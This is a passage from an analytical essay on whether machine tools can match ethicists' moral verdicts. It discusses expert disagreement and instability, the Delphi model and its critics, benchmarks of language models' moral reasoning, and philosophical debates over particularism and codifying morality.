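*A multi-facility comparative study of agreement contents on ethical issues* (Shimizu, Higa and colleagues, 2024) compared how 12 experienced Japanese hospitals handled two simulated cases and found more agreement. Many of the hospitals emphasized building a relationship with the patient and family, then finding out or inferring what the patient wanted, though they differed in the details. This is reassuring about how the hospitals work but less helpful for calibrating a tool, because consultants who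 agree that somebody should first ask what the patient wants may still disagree about what to do once they know.

The references that clinical ethicists cite can also disagree. Stacey Kusterbeck, writing for a medical trade publisher, describes research on which references they use. Two of the most popular on potentially inappropriate treatment were statements by professional societies that define the term differently and can support opposite recommendations. METHAD did poorly on requests for futile treatment, a closely related topic. Disagreement among the sources of its answers may explain part of that failure, and better weights would not fix that part.

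### The same person on different days

Experts might also disagree with themselves, though the best measurements of this come from members of the public. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people online to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They analyzed 19 participants in a first study and 52 in a second. In the second study, six comparisons came up twice in every session. Participants gave their usual answer at least 99 percent of the time on the three comparisons with an obvious answer, and 86 to 88 percent of the time on the three controversial ones. All but five of the 52 changed their answer to at least one of the six.

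Keswani and colleagues found much the same in their larger study of 404 lay people, who departed from their usual answers 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. Boerstler and colleagues mention an earlier study of dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8 to 20 percent of participants changed their verdict.

Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason for the inconsistency. In the second study, participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 on one comparison. They were also less consistent when the weights fitted to their other choices gave the two patients similar scores, as one would expect if they were wavering over close calls. In the kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while explaining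 their reasons.

Most of the disagreement in these studies, though, was between people. In one controversial comparison, participants chose patient A 53 percent of the time and patient B 47 percent. The average participant gave the same answer 86 percent of the time when asked again, so the split did not come mainly from indecision. A model of the majority would match only 53 percent of the answers to this comparison, whereas a separate model for each person could match 86 percent.

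This weakens one argument for replacing experts with formulas, which is that formulas remove noise. Averaging one person's answers over several days probably does remove noise, but averaging across people who steadily hold different views mostly overrules the minority.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80 percent of pairs. Some of the disagreement is due to the method. Even for an invented judge who followed a fixed rule without error, models from different sessions agreed on only 89 percent of pairs, because the 60 choices in a session are too few to determine the rule. If a designer calibrates twice and gets different weights, the expert has not necessarily changed.

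Keswani and colleagues caution that medical professionals may behave differently from their participants. Ethicists who have thought about kidney allocation for years may well be steadier. But in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, philosophers who said their opinions were stable were no less affected by the order of the cases, so a designer should measure experts' stability instead of asking them about it.

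### Who counts as an expert

Researchers usually choose experts by training or practice, which are easy to check. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy. Of these, 64 percent had doctorates, and the rest had lower degrees and relevant professional experience. The experiments on order and wording show that a doctorate doesn't protect against irrelevant influences, and the Norwegian study shows that a seat on an ethics committee doesn't guarantee knowledge of the law.

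A track record would be better evidence of expertise, but ethics has no independent outcomes against which to check an ethicist's verdicts. Anyone who checked them directly would already have to know the right verdicts, and would then have little need of the ethicist. Checking them against other ethicists' verdicts invites the charge of circularity, because we would first have to know that those ethicists are experts.

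Public opinion does not settle who counts as a moral expert. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, found that lay people associate moral experts with a virtuous character and concern for others, and give formal qualifications less weight than they do for other kinds of expert. They suggested professional judges as examples, but the judges did not attribute these characteristics to themselves and did not strongly believe that moral expertise exists.

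Defenders of moral expertise often compare philosophers with lawyers or mathematicians, whose training improves their judgment within their field. The results on order and wording count against this comparison if moral expertise means having reliable first reactions to short stories, but it might instead mean reasoning well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite one study in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much better than comparison groups, and another in which philosophers did unusually well on math problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Discussing Horvath and Wiegmann's results, the philosopher Alastair Norcross pointed out that moral judgments can be reliable even if intuitions about cases are not.

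This seems the best defense available, but it doesn't help tools calibrated to quick verdicts. If ethicists are better than others mainly at argument, a designer should collect their verdicts after they have debated the cases. The REV survey, which people filled in online, collected something closer to first reactions.

Designers can avoid part of the circularity by using tests that don't require knowing the right verdict. They can check whether candidates know the relevant law and medicine, whether they give the same answer to the same case a week later, and whether rewording a case changes their minds. These tests can only disqualify people. For example, a judge who always favored the younger patient would pass the last two. Selecting for consistency could also favor people with simple views, since Keswani and colleagues found that people who took more features into account were less consistent.

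A tool can match a group's verdicts whether or not the group deserves its authority, so Reed and Jones's claim doesn't depend on solving this problem completely. But they do need to name the group, because different groups give different verdicts. *Bioethicists Today* (2024), a survey of 824 American bioethicists, found that they were more likely than the public to think abortion is permissible and less likely to think paying organ donors is permissible. Their general moral commitments also predicted their views on particular issues, so a designer who recruits mostly consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, is likely to get a different tool than a designer who doesn't.

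### Automating only where experts agree

The Andersons propose to handle disagreement by letting machines decide only where ethicists agree. The kidney studies give this proposal some support. In comparisons where more than 99 percent of answers favored the same patient, individuals also hardly ever changed their minds, so a tool limited to such cases would have stable judgments to match.

Finding those cases takes more experts than designers usually consult. If 80 percent of all ethicists favor one verdict, a panel of five will be unanimous 33 percent of the time. The Andersons' own test used a panel of five, so ethicists as a whole may well disagree about some of the dilemmas on which it was unanimous. Ruling out a dissenting minority of one in ten with 95 percent confidence takes a unanimous panel of about 29. The agreement should also hold when the dilemma is reworded. In the disease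 example, most philosophers favored the gamble in one version and most rejected it in the other.

A working tool must also recognize agreed cases that no panel has seen. It could withhold a verdict when the weighted sums for the two options are close, since people waver most over close calls. This would catch many contested cases, but not wrong verdicts where the sums are far apart. Early versions of METHAD were far off about patients who refused very beneficial treatment. Most ethicists agree about those patients, so the proposal would have left these verdicts to METHAD.

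Someone also has to choose how much agreement is enough and whose agreement counts. In the survey of American bioethicists, 87 percent thought abortion ethically permissible, so a tool could issue a verdict on abortion if it required 85 percent agreement among bioethicists, but not if it required 90 percent. Many members of the public would reject that verdict, and could reasonably object that a small and unusually uniform profession had decided the question for them.

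Demaree-Cotton and colleagues' objection that people need the least help with agreed cases is strongest in hospitals. Of the seven patients in a vegetative state, the tool could have advised on only one, whose instructions and family already agreed. The objection is weaker for a machine that must act before anyone can consult a person, because it must also get the easy cases right. But a driverless car cannot abstain from a contested case, because braking, swerving and carrying on all have consequences. Its designers therefore have to choose a default, and ethicists may disagree about that too.

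Withholding a verdict is safer in military planning, where a commander can decide without the tool. But it would remove most of the tool's purpose, because plans that reach the final comparison usually involve conflicts between serious harms. The experts were so divided on REV's six dilemmas that a tool requiring broad agreement would probably have returned no verdicts.

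## Language models that match verdicts without a list of factors

Every tool described so far needed somebody to choose its inputs. A language model takes an ordinary description of a case, and nobody has to specify which parts matter. If such a model matched experts on new cases, we would not need to identify what sways them. It would differ somewhat from the tool Reed and Jones had in mind, though, because its input would depend on who described the case. Two witnesses who would enter the same number of deaths into a formula will still describe the event in different words.

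### Delphi

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, the best-known model of this kind, in October 2021. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe how they took a language model that already did well on commonsense questions and trained it on 1.7 million moral judgments about everyday situations. Delphi rates "ignoring a phone call from my friend" as rude, but its output changes to "it's ok" if the description adds that the two friends have just had a fight.

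Delphi learned from the judgments of crowdworkers, people paid online for small tasks, rather than experts. Most of these workers were educated white Americans. The 1.7 million judgments also include variants that software produced. For example, the software used the rule that it is kind to protect other people's feelings to produce a statement that doing so is rude, with an answer rejecting that statement.

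The team tested Delphi on held-out examples. Some were situations to label as good, bad or up to the individual, and others were moral statements to accept or reject. Delphi also generated free-text answers, and three new crowdworkers decided by majority whether each was plausible. The team gave GPT-3, the general-purpose model in the comparison, 30 solved examples before testing it.

| Test | Delphi | GPT-3 | Always giving the most common label |
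| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Situations, three labels | 80.4% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| Situations, "good" and "up to the individual" merged | 93.5% | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| Statements, accept or reject | 98.0% | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Situations, answer in words rated plausible | 91.2% | 83.9% | – |
| Statements, answer in words rated plausible | 94.3% | 81.6% | – |

The figure people usually cite, 92.8 percent, seems to be the share of Delphi's answers that raters found plausible, since it equals the average of the last two rows. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, instead presents it as the rate at which Delphi matches crowdworkers' labels. Plausibility is an easier test, because several different answers to one question can all be plausible. The strictest figure is the 80.4 percent in the first row, which is still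 about twice what a program would score by always giving the most common label.

No one gave Delphi a rule that a recent fight excuses an ignored call. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a tool's builders must identify the factors that shape moral judgments, as long as the tool only has to match ordinary people's verdicts on cases like those it learned from.

It did need examples in which context changes the verdict. In one experiment, the team trained two smaller models, one on bare actions such as "speaking" and one on a mixture that included actions in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The second model was more accurate (89.7 against 87.1 percent) with a seventh of the data. METHAD also needed such examples, because it learned too little from cases in which benefit and autonomy rarely conflicted.

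### Where the match breaks down

Delphi labels practicing the drums "okay" at 12:15pm and "rude" at 12:30pm. It correctly labels killing a bear or a cute bear as wrong, but mislabels killing an ugly bear. It labels genocide "okay" if it creates jobs, and eating with the left hand in India "normal", although many people there consider it unclean. These answers suggest that Delphi relies partly on stand-ins, like the floodgate tool that counted buildings instead of homeless people. A phrase such as "creates jobs" usually accompanies good actions, so it makes a description sound better whatever else is in it.

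The team also combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 percent of them, most often those about poor and homeless people. When the team replaced "have" with "should have", Delphi rejected only 0.2 percent. Some of the original errors may not be moral errors, because the first wording can also be read as a claim about what poor people can do in practice.

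One of the team's repairs, Delphi-Hybrid, is directly relevant to whether knowing the factors helps. It breaks a description into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases of the whole, and adds verdicts from ten explicit rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "do not kill". It then chooses the answer that leaves the fewest serious contradictions among all these verdicts. On "mass genocide for greater good", the rule against killing counteracts the pleasant sound of "greater good", and the final verdict is negative. Compared with plain Delphi, the hybrid did 3.7 percent better on provocative questions from users of the public demo and 2 percent worse on ordinary held-out examples.

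Both changes are small, but the pattern fits the earlier distinction between two meanings of "robust". Delphi matched people on familiar cases without stated factors, but a short list of rules helped on strange ones.

### The dispute with Talat and colleagues

Delphi attracted millions of queries and a lot of criticism. Three weeks after its release, Talat, Blix and colleagues published a detailed critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), which they developed further in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They object to the whole project of predicting moral verdicts from text and call such models unsafe however accurate they are.

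Some of their objections concern what Delphi learned. Its answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "it's bad", which is sensible health advice but hardly a moral judgment. Jiang and colleagues defend their broad approach by citing psychologists who find no clear boundary between morality and social convention. That defense applies to rudeness in libraries but not to allergies. A high score on this mix of questions doesn't show how well Delphi does on the moral ones.

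Talat and colleagues also point out that a sentence is a poor substitute for a situation. They cite an experiment in which people resolved dilemmas differently when they acted in virtual reality than when they read a text. This weakens the case that Delphi works without anyone choosing factors, because whoever writes "killing a bear to save a child" has already chosen to mention the child and leave out the weather.

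The longest disagreement is over whether Delphi merely describes moral opinion. Jiang and colleagues say it does, and compare it to the World Values Survey, which reports moral views around the world without endorsing them. Talat and colleagues reply that outputting a moral judgment is prescriptive, whatever the designers intend. The critics have the better argument, because the survey reports how many people in a country hold a view, while Delphi outputs "it's wrong" with no percentage or population. An output such as "70 percent of American crowdworkers would object" would be much closer to a survey.

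Jiang and colleagues are more convincing on inconsistency. Talat and colleagues had argued that conflicting judgments can't yield a coherent ethics. Jiang and colleagues reply that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and revise them until they fit together. They admit that Delphi doesn't do this and say that nobody should use it as a moral authority. They take no position on whether a majority's verdict is also justified.

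Two years later Jiang and Talat, who led the two papers, gave a joint talk, *On the Outcomes of Scientific Disagreements on Machine Morality* (2023). Jiang's part included an example that supports the critics. If one person condemns a lie that protects a friend's feelings and another approves of it, the average verdict is neutral, the same as for wearing a blue shirt, which nobody cares about.

### Tests that use ethicists

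Delphi imitates the public, so it can't show whether a model would match experts, and neither can most later tests. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate language models' moral competence. Three quarters compared the models' answers with reference answers, but the sources of those ranged from crowdworkers to specialists. The survey's example of a test against expert judgment, by Balas and colleagues (2024), used eight medical vignettes. With eight cases, a model could get a perfect score even if its true agreement rate were below 70 percent.

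Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) instead studied how people judge a model's moral advice compared with a professional ethicist's. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), people can perceive models' justifications and advice as comparable to or better than those of professional ethicists. This finding is about perceived expertise. Readers can find a model's fluent answer as wise as an ethicist's even when the two recommend opposite actions.

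Kilov and colleagues had people judge the separate steps of moral reasoning. Six models and a group of lay people read short cases and answered five questions: which features mattered morally, how much each mattered, why it mattered, what the overall verdict was, and what else they would want to know. Nearly 600 raters then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each question.

The first experiment used 12 vignettes from published collections. The second used 12 new cases in which irrelevant details surrounded the relevant ones, and added answers from professional philosophers. The table shows the share of comparisons each model would win against the lay answer on the first question, calculated from the fitted scores. A dash means the difference from the lay answer was not statistically significant.

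| Source of answer | Published vignettes | New cases with irrelevant detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |
| Philosophers | not included | – |

Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, though only DeepSeek and Claude went from better than lay people to worse. GPT-4o and o1 lost their lead, and none of the differences was large. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores of particular models are weak evidence of how current ones would perform.

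The philosophers did no better than lay people on any question. This may be another sign that philosophical training does little for judgments about short cases, but the comparison put the philosophers at a disadvantage. Kilov and colleagues had picked the best of several lay answers to each case, and the raters were also lay people, who may not notice what a philosopher does better. The raters didn't agree much either. In the second experiment, an average of 73 percent sided with the majority, compared with the 64 percent expected if eight raters each tossed a coin.

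### Is finding the relevant facts the harder part?

In the second experiment, some models did worse than lay people at picking out relevant features and weighting them, but none did significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Kilov and colleagues infer that published vignettes spare models the hardest part of the task, which is picking out what is relevant, because the vignettes' writers have already removed almost everything else. The survey by Snoswell and colleagues suggests that nearly all tests share this fault. Only one of the 69 papers gave models a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether a model can tell when it needs to know more.

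The inference is plausible, but the two experiments differed in more than irrelevant detail. The published vignettes, or discussions of them, may have been in the models' training data. Kilov and colleagues used GPT-4o to remove morally loaded language from the new cases, which takes away clues even when every fact is relevant. The lay answers came from new people, and most of the raters were now British instead of North American. A cleaner test would give the same models and people two versions of each new case, one with the irrelevant details and one without.

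Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the pessimistic studies, including one Lazar wrote with Kilov, overstate their case. In MoReBench, philosophers had listed what a good analysis of each dilemma should cover, and models' essays covered only 60 to 75 percent of it. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write the same kind of list for 100 of the dilemmas, and another model judged how much of the philosophers' content each list captured.

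| Model | Captured by its list | Captured by its essay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar are right that an essay leaves things out for reasons of space and style, so an omission doesn't prove a lack of knowledge. But the small models' results are a reason to be cautious about the lists. LLaMA 3.1 8B is far weaker than Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet its lists captured more. Perhaps both models have all the relevant knowledge, or perhaps much of the lists' content is generic, and an entry such as "considers the effects on everyone involved" earns credit on almost any dilemma. Researchers could test this by scoring a model's list for one dilemma against the philosophers' list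 for another.

Zhu and Lazar also had two models rewrite the 44 percent of philosophers' criteria that seemed too specific, which raised the average essay score from 71 to 89 percent. Vaguer criteria are easier to meet, so the increase doesn't show whether the original criteria were badly written or required the kind of detail that separates a good analysis from a passable one.

These dilemmas were carefully edited. Listing the considerations in a tidy dilemma is a different skill from noticing, in 40 pages of hospital notes, that the daughter who speaks for the patient stands to inherit the house. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could do well on their test and still fail in messier settings. Neither study reports how often a model and a philosopher reach the same verdict.

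### How much the wording matters

A language model can give different verdicts to users who agree on all the facts, whereas a formula always gives the same verdict for the same numbers. Kilov and colleagues cite a 2022 study of models that outscored people on ethics datasets. The researchers reversed the models' verdicts by rewording cases without changing their moral content. Zhu and Lazar cite Shaw and colleagues (2026), who found that irrelevant emotional context can shift models' moral judgments by more than 30 percent, even in cases with little ambiguity.

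People are also sensitive to wording, and a model that copied philosophers perfectly would change its choice in the disease example. But Cheung and colleagues (2025) report that language models show stronger versions of human biases in moral decisions, so imitation may not fully explain their sensitivity to wording.

Training a model to be more consistent may not improve its verdicts. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers had a model write moral arguments, compare them in pairs and learn from its own rankings. Its decisions became more consistent without a matching improvement in moral judgment on held-out tests.

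Models' verdicts can also be too uniform. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that large models agree closely with the public's overall preferences in the Moral Machine, the experiment on self-driving cars, but apply those preferences almost every time, even where people are divided. Always giving the majority's answer raises a model's agreement rate but leaves out the minority's view.

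Larger models may not fix this. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations and found that larger models match the public's preferences in the Moral Machine better. But *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) used a questionnaire about broad values, such as loyalty and fairness, and found that more capable models differ more from a representative human sample. The two results are compatible because the Moral Machine covers a narrow task, choosing whom a car should spare. So a designer can't assume that a model that matches people on one kind of moral question will match them on another.

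### Using a model to look for factors

In the 2023 talk, Jiang listed finding the "morally salient factors that impact human moral decision-making" as an open problem. This is almost exactly the condition Reed and Jones had set ten years earlier. Delphi had not met it, because predicting verdicts does not produce a list of the reasons for them.

Kaleido, one of the projects that followed Delphi, tries to produce such lists. It takes a situation, generates values, rights and duties that might bear on it, estimates how relevant each one is, and indicates whether it counts for or against the action. Its training data came from GPT-4, and human annotators judged 91 percent of the entries correct. For a man driving 50 miles an hour over the limit to get his wife to a hospital, the entries include her well-being, his duty to protect his family and other people's right to safety. In the earlier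 example of a speeding driver, GenEth's ethicist thought of harm to the passenger only after two verdicts contradicted each other, but Kaleido could have suggested it at the start.

Kaleido may also help identify contested cases. Jiang and Talat report that people's decisions vary more when the considerations Kaleido lists conflict. A tool meant to withhold verdicts on contested cases could use such conflicts as a warning.

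These lists contain things that could matter, which may not be the things that sway experts. Zhu and Lazar's results also show that a long list can easily look more informative than it is. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, they counted 5,748 entries that only the models had and 2,542 that only the philosophers had. But about 59 percent of the models' extra entries concerned how to reason well, such as framing the dilemma fairly or admitting uncertainty. On consequences, harms and benefits, the philosophers had slightly more unique entries than the models (917 against 878).

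Another option is to look inside a model. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports that a simple formula, applied to a model's internal numbers, could identify which broad moral concern a text raised, so the model contains this information. To show that the model's verdict depends on it, researchers would have to change those numbers and see whether the verdict changes. Even then, they would not yet have learned anything about how experts judge.

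The most practical use of these models may be to screen factors before experiments with experts. A model can judge all 4,096 cases of a twelve-factor experiment, each in several wordings, while an expert might manage a few hundred. Researchers could keep the factors and interactions that affect the model's verdicts in every wording, then test those on experts. This would help with factors whose average effect is zero, like the patient's capacity to decide in the earlier example, because the model can judge enough cases to reveal the interaction.

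The second step is essential because such a screen of Delphi alone might have led researchers to conclude that people care whether a bear is ugly. A screen can also miss factors that affect experts but not the model. The bioethics consultants' recommendations for patients in a vegetative state varied with what the consultants would want for themselves, and varying the patient's description would not reveal this.

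## Whether moral verdicts follow a pattern in the facts

Researchers can find out how factors combine only if the factors combine in some regular way, and several philosophers doubt that they do. These philosophers think a wise person judges each case well without relying on any rule that leads from the facts to the verdict, and that nobody could write such a rule down. If they are right, nobody could fully meet Reed and Jones's condition, however good the experiments.

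### What supervenience guarantees

Most people on both sides of this debate accept that the moral supervenes on the descriptive, which means two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. If leaving one patient untreated is wrong and leaving another untreated is permissible, the cases must also differ in some other way, such as what each patient asked for.

Supervenience implies that a complete table could exist, listing the correct verdict for every possible description of a case. But such a table might be useless to a designer. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no facts are enough to describe any case. The table then has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, rows. Supervenience would hold even if somebody filled in the verdicts by tossing a coin, and a designer who had seen a million of those verdicts would still know nothing about the other 48,576. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia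 of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), both sides generally agree that such a table is not a moral principle, because it is full of irrelevant facts and explains nothing.

The dispute is over whether morality is codifiable, meaning that a finite rule could give the right verdict on a case from its descriptive facts. The million-row table is finite too, so codifiability is only interesting if the rule is much shorter than the table. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), the philosopher Marcello Guarini calls a standard "surveyable" if its length and complexity are limited.

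Supervenience guarantees even less for a tool, because it concerns all the descriptive facts and a tool has only its inputs. Two floods with the same deaths, homelessness and lost facilities may still differ morally, perhaps because the river authority had promised one town that its gate would stay shut. Supervenience also doesn't guarantee that experts respond only to the facts of the case. For instance, philosophers' choices in the disease example depended heavily on its wording.

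### McDowell on rules and exceptions

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) agrees with Aristotle that the best generalizations about how to behave are true only for the most part. He argues that however carefully people turn their moral outlook into rules, they will meet cases in which applying the rules mechanically seems wrong to them. This can happen even if they haven't changed their minds, because the rules never captured what they thought.

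One of McDowell's examples is kindness. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sometimes the important fact is that somebody has a right, and sparing another person's feelings would be wrong. Recognizing those occasions takes a sense of fairness as well as sympathy. A ranking of concerns would settle such conflicts, but McDowell thinks nobody could lay one down in advance, even with a separate ranking for each type of situation. His view rules out both REV's fixed weights and the obvious improvement, which is to vary the weights by type of situation.

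According to McDowell, a virtuous person sees one fact as the salient one and acts on it, as when someone skips a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. He says the salient fact silences competing reasons instead of outweighing them. To a courageous person who sees that a rescue is necessary, the danger is no reason at all to leave, whereas in a weighted sum it would still count for something. A formula could imitate silencing by setting the weight on danger to zero under certain conditions. Those conditions are hard to state, since McDowell accepts that whether courage requires facing a risk depends on how grave the risk is and how much is at stake.

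McDowell's positive case for this is brief. He says that codification should look implausible "to an unprejudiced eye", and spends most of the argument on the prejudice, which is the belief that consistent judgment must follow a formula. He borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008. Everything up to 1000 fitted the instruction, so no finite run of correct answers proves that a mechanism in the pupil's mind guarantees the rest. McDowell concludes that even arithmetic depends on people sharing a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. If so, depending on that shared sense does not make moral judgment any less rational.

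This removes one reason to think that morality must be codifiable, but gives little reason to think that morality isn't. The rule "add 2" is codifiable, and any calculator can follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that if the argument applies wherever people use concepts or reason, moral principles may be no worse off than the rules of logic.

A tool could also be useful despite the exceptions McDowell describes. Rules that hold for the most part might match a virtuous person's verdicts in 95 percent of cases or in 60, and we can't tell which from his argument. But if he is right, a designer can't list the exceptions in advance, so the tool would sometimes be wrong without warning.

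In another essay, "Non-cognitivism and Rule-Following", McDowell suggests that the things a moral term covers may have no common shape in descriptive terms. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, illustrates this with an elderly man who puts on colorful costumes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would regard this as filial piety. An outsider could watch several performances, notice everything they have in common, and still not understand why they count as filial piety.

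This shapelessness thesis has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that the meaning of "pious" doesn't specify any descriptive pattern, although someone who knew which actions were pious might still discover one. The stronger version is that there is no pattern to discover. Only the stronger version would stop a designer who has plenty of examples, but Tsu points out that McDowell claims only that there need not be a pattern.

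### Features that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, denies that moral thought depends on principles. On this view, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains, principles are like crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need.

The main argument for particularism is holism about reasons, the thesis that a feature can count for an action in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. The fact that a remark is funny can be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or irrelevant. In *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism*, Levine gives the example of returning a borrowed item, which is usually good but wrong if the lender turns out to have stolen it.

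A moral verdict can change as more facts come in even if each feature always counts in the same direction, so such changes are not enough to establish holism. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) imagine learning that an action broke a promise and judging it wrong, then learning that it saved a life and judging it right, then learning that it caused many more deaths and judging it wrong again. Fixed weights can produce these verdicts. If the broken promise counts as −1, each life saved as 10 and each life lost as −10, the score goes from −1 to 9, and then to −41 if five people died.

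The case of the stolen item is harder. Suppose the borrower can either return it to the lender or take it to the police. Let R be 1 for returning it and 0 for going to the police, and let S be 1 if the lender stole it and 0 if the lender owns it. A tool calculates the score aR + bS + c, where a and b are weights and c is a constant, and approves an action if the score is above zero.

| Action | R | S | Right verdict | Condition on the weights |
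| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give it back to its owner | 1 | 0 | Approve | a + c > 0 |
| Take the owner's property to the police | 0 | 0 | Reject | c < 0 |
| Give it back to a thief | 1 | 1 | Reject | a + b + c < 0 |
| Take stolen property to the police | 0 | 1 | Approve | b + c > 0 |

Adding the two conditions for approval gives a + b + 2c > 0, and adding the two for rejection gives a + b + 2c < 0. No weights can satisfy both, so every weighted sum gets at least one of the four cases wrong. With an interaction term, the product of R and S, the score 2R + 2S − 4RS − 1 comes to 1, −1, −1 and 1, which is the correct sign in all four cases.

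Comparative tools fail for a simpler reason. Whether the lender stole the item doesn't depend on what the borrower does, so S cancels out when the tool subtracts one option's weighted sum from the other's, and the tool ranks the same option higher in both situations. The same thing happens to any fact that two options share, such as which side started a war. With the interaction included, giving the item back outscores the other option by 2 − 4S, which is 2 if the lender owns the item and −2 if the lender stole it.

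GenEth's clauses don't solve this either. They let priorities between duties vary, but doing better by a duty can never count against an action. If the ethicist has listed only a duty to return borrowed things, the case of an honest lender and the case of a lender who stole the item get the same coding but opposite verdicts. Adding the obvious feature, that the lender is a thief, doesn't remove the contradiction, because it is true whether or not the borrower returns the item, so the two options don't differ on it. The ethicist has to think of a feature on which they do differ, such as respect for the owner's rights.

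Redescribing the input in this way is an alternative to using interactions. If the input is "helps the item reach its owner", a single positive weight gives all the right verdicts. Some of Dancy's opponents apply the same approach to reasons in general, treating a reason and the conditions it depends on as one larger reason that always counts the same way. The formula becomes simpler, but the input is harder to record, because anyone can see who received the item, while establishing who owns it may take a court.

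Holism therefore doesn't rule out codifying morality. Generalists, who defend moral principles, point out that Immanuel Kant was arguably a holist of this sort. On their reading, he held that a feature's relevance varies according to a rule. The fact that an action would make someone happy, for example, counts in its favor only if the happiness is consistent with Kant's supreme principle, the categorical imperative.

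### The price of interactions

Twenty yes-or-no facts have 190 possible interactions between pairs and 1,140 among three facts. Some moral distinctions seem to involve interactions among three facts. For example, giving the item back to the thief may be right if the thief has since compensated the owner in full. The effect of R then depends on S, and the effect of S depends on the compensation.

A formula with every possible interaction has 1,048,576 terms, one for each row of the table of verdicts, so it can reproduce any table. Adding interactions can therefore always account for Dancy's examples, but it helps in practice only if almost all of the interactions are zero or small, because the twelve-factor experiment showed that experts can't judge enough cases to estimate many of them.

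A stronger form of particularism would block this reply. Selim Berker uses "noncombinatorialism" for the view that the way the reasons in a case combine into a verdict can't be written as a finite expression. He attributes this view to particularists and argues that they can't coherently hold it alongside holism. To call something a reason is to say that it counts in favor of an action, and he thinks "counts in favor" loses its meaning if we can say nothing general about how reasons contribute to the verdict.

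Particularists might answer that we can understand what a reason contributes in each case without having a formula that covers all cases. But a designer could not build a working formula from that alone.

### Ross's list without weights

W. D. Ross, one of the sources for REV's principles, took a position between the two camps in 1930. He gave a fixed list of what he called prima facie duties, such as the duty of gratitude. Each always creates an obligation of some kind and so always counts in the same direction, but the duties have no fixed weights, and another duty may matter more in the circumstances. Ross saw no use in looking for exceptionless principles about what a person should do overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore describes him as a generalist about prima facie duties who appears to be a particularist about overall duty.

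A tool that used only Ross's list of duties could give a verdict when one option does at least as well by every duty and better by some, as in floods A to C. In floods D to F, it would have to leave the choice to a person. REV's fixed weights and GenEth's learned rules each add a way to decide when duties conflict, which Ross left out. Whether either captures experts' judgment is an empirical question. If experts' priorities depend on a few circumstances that someone can describe, a rule with a few interactions may capture their judgment.

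Guarini (2013) defends fixed directions with three versions of a story about a large man who is stuck in the only exit from a cave, trapping many people inside. They can escape by killing him in the first version, by seriously injuring him in the second, and by asking him to make an effort to move in the third. Killing him seems much more like injuring him than like asking him to move. If saving many lives stopped the killing from counting against the action, the first version should be as innocent as the third. Guarini concludes that killing still counts against the action even if saving many lives outweighs it. This is persuasive about killing, and it gives good reason to doubt McDowell's suggestion that competing reasons always stop counting. But it doesn't show that every feature keeps its direction, and funniness plainly doesn't.

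### Could anyone learn a patternless morality?

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that morality must have a pattern because people learn it. Children hear "right" and "wrong" applied to a limited number of cases and then apply the words to new ones, often in agreement with everyone else. The best explanation, they say, is that the actions people call right have something descriptive in common that learners pick up, even if nobody can put it into words.

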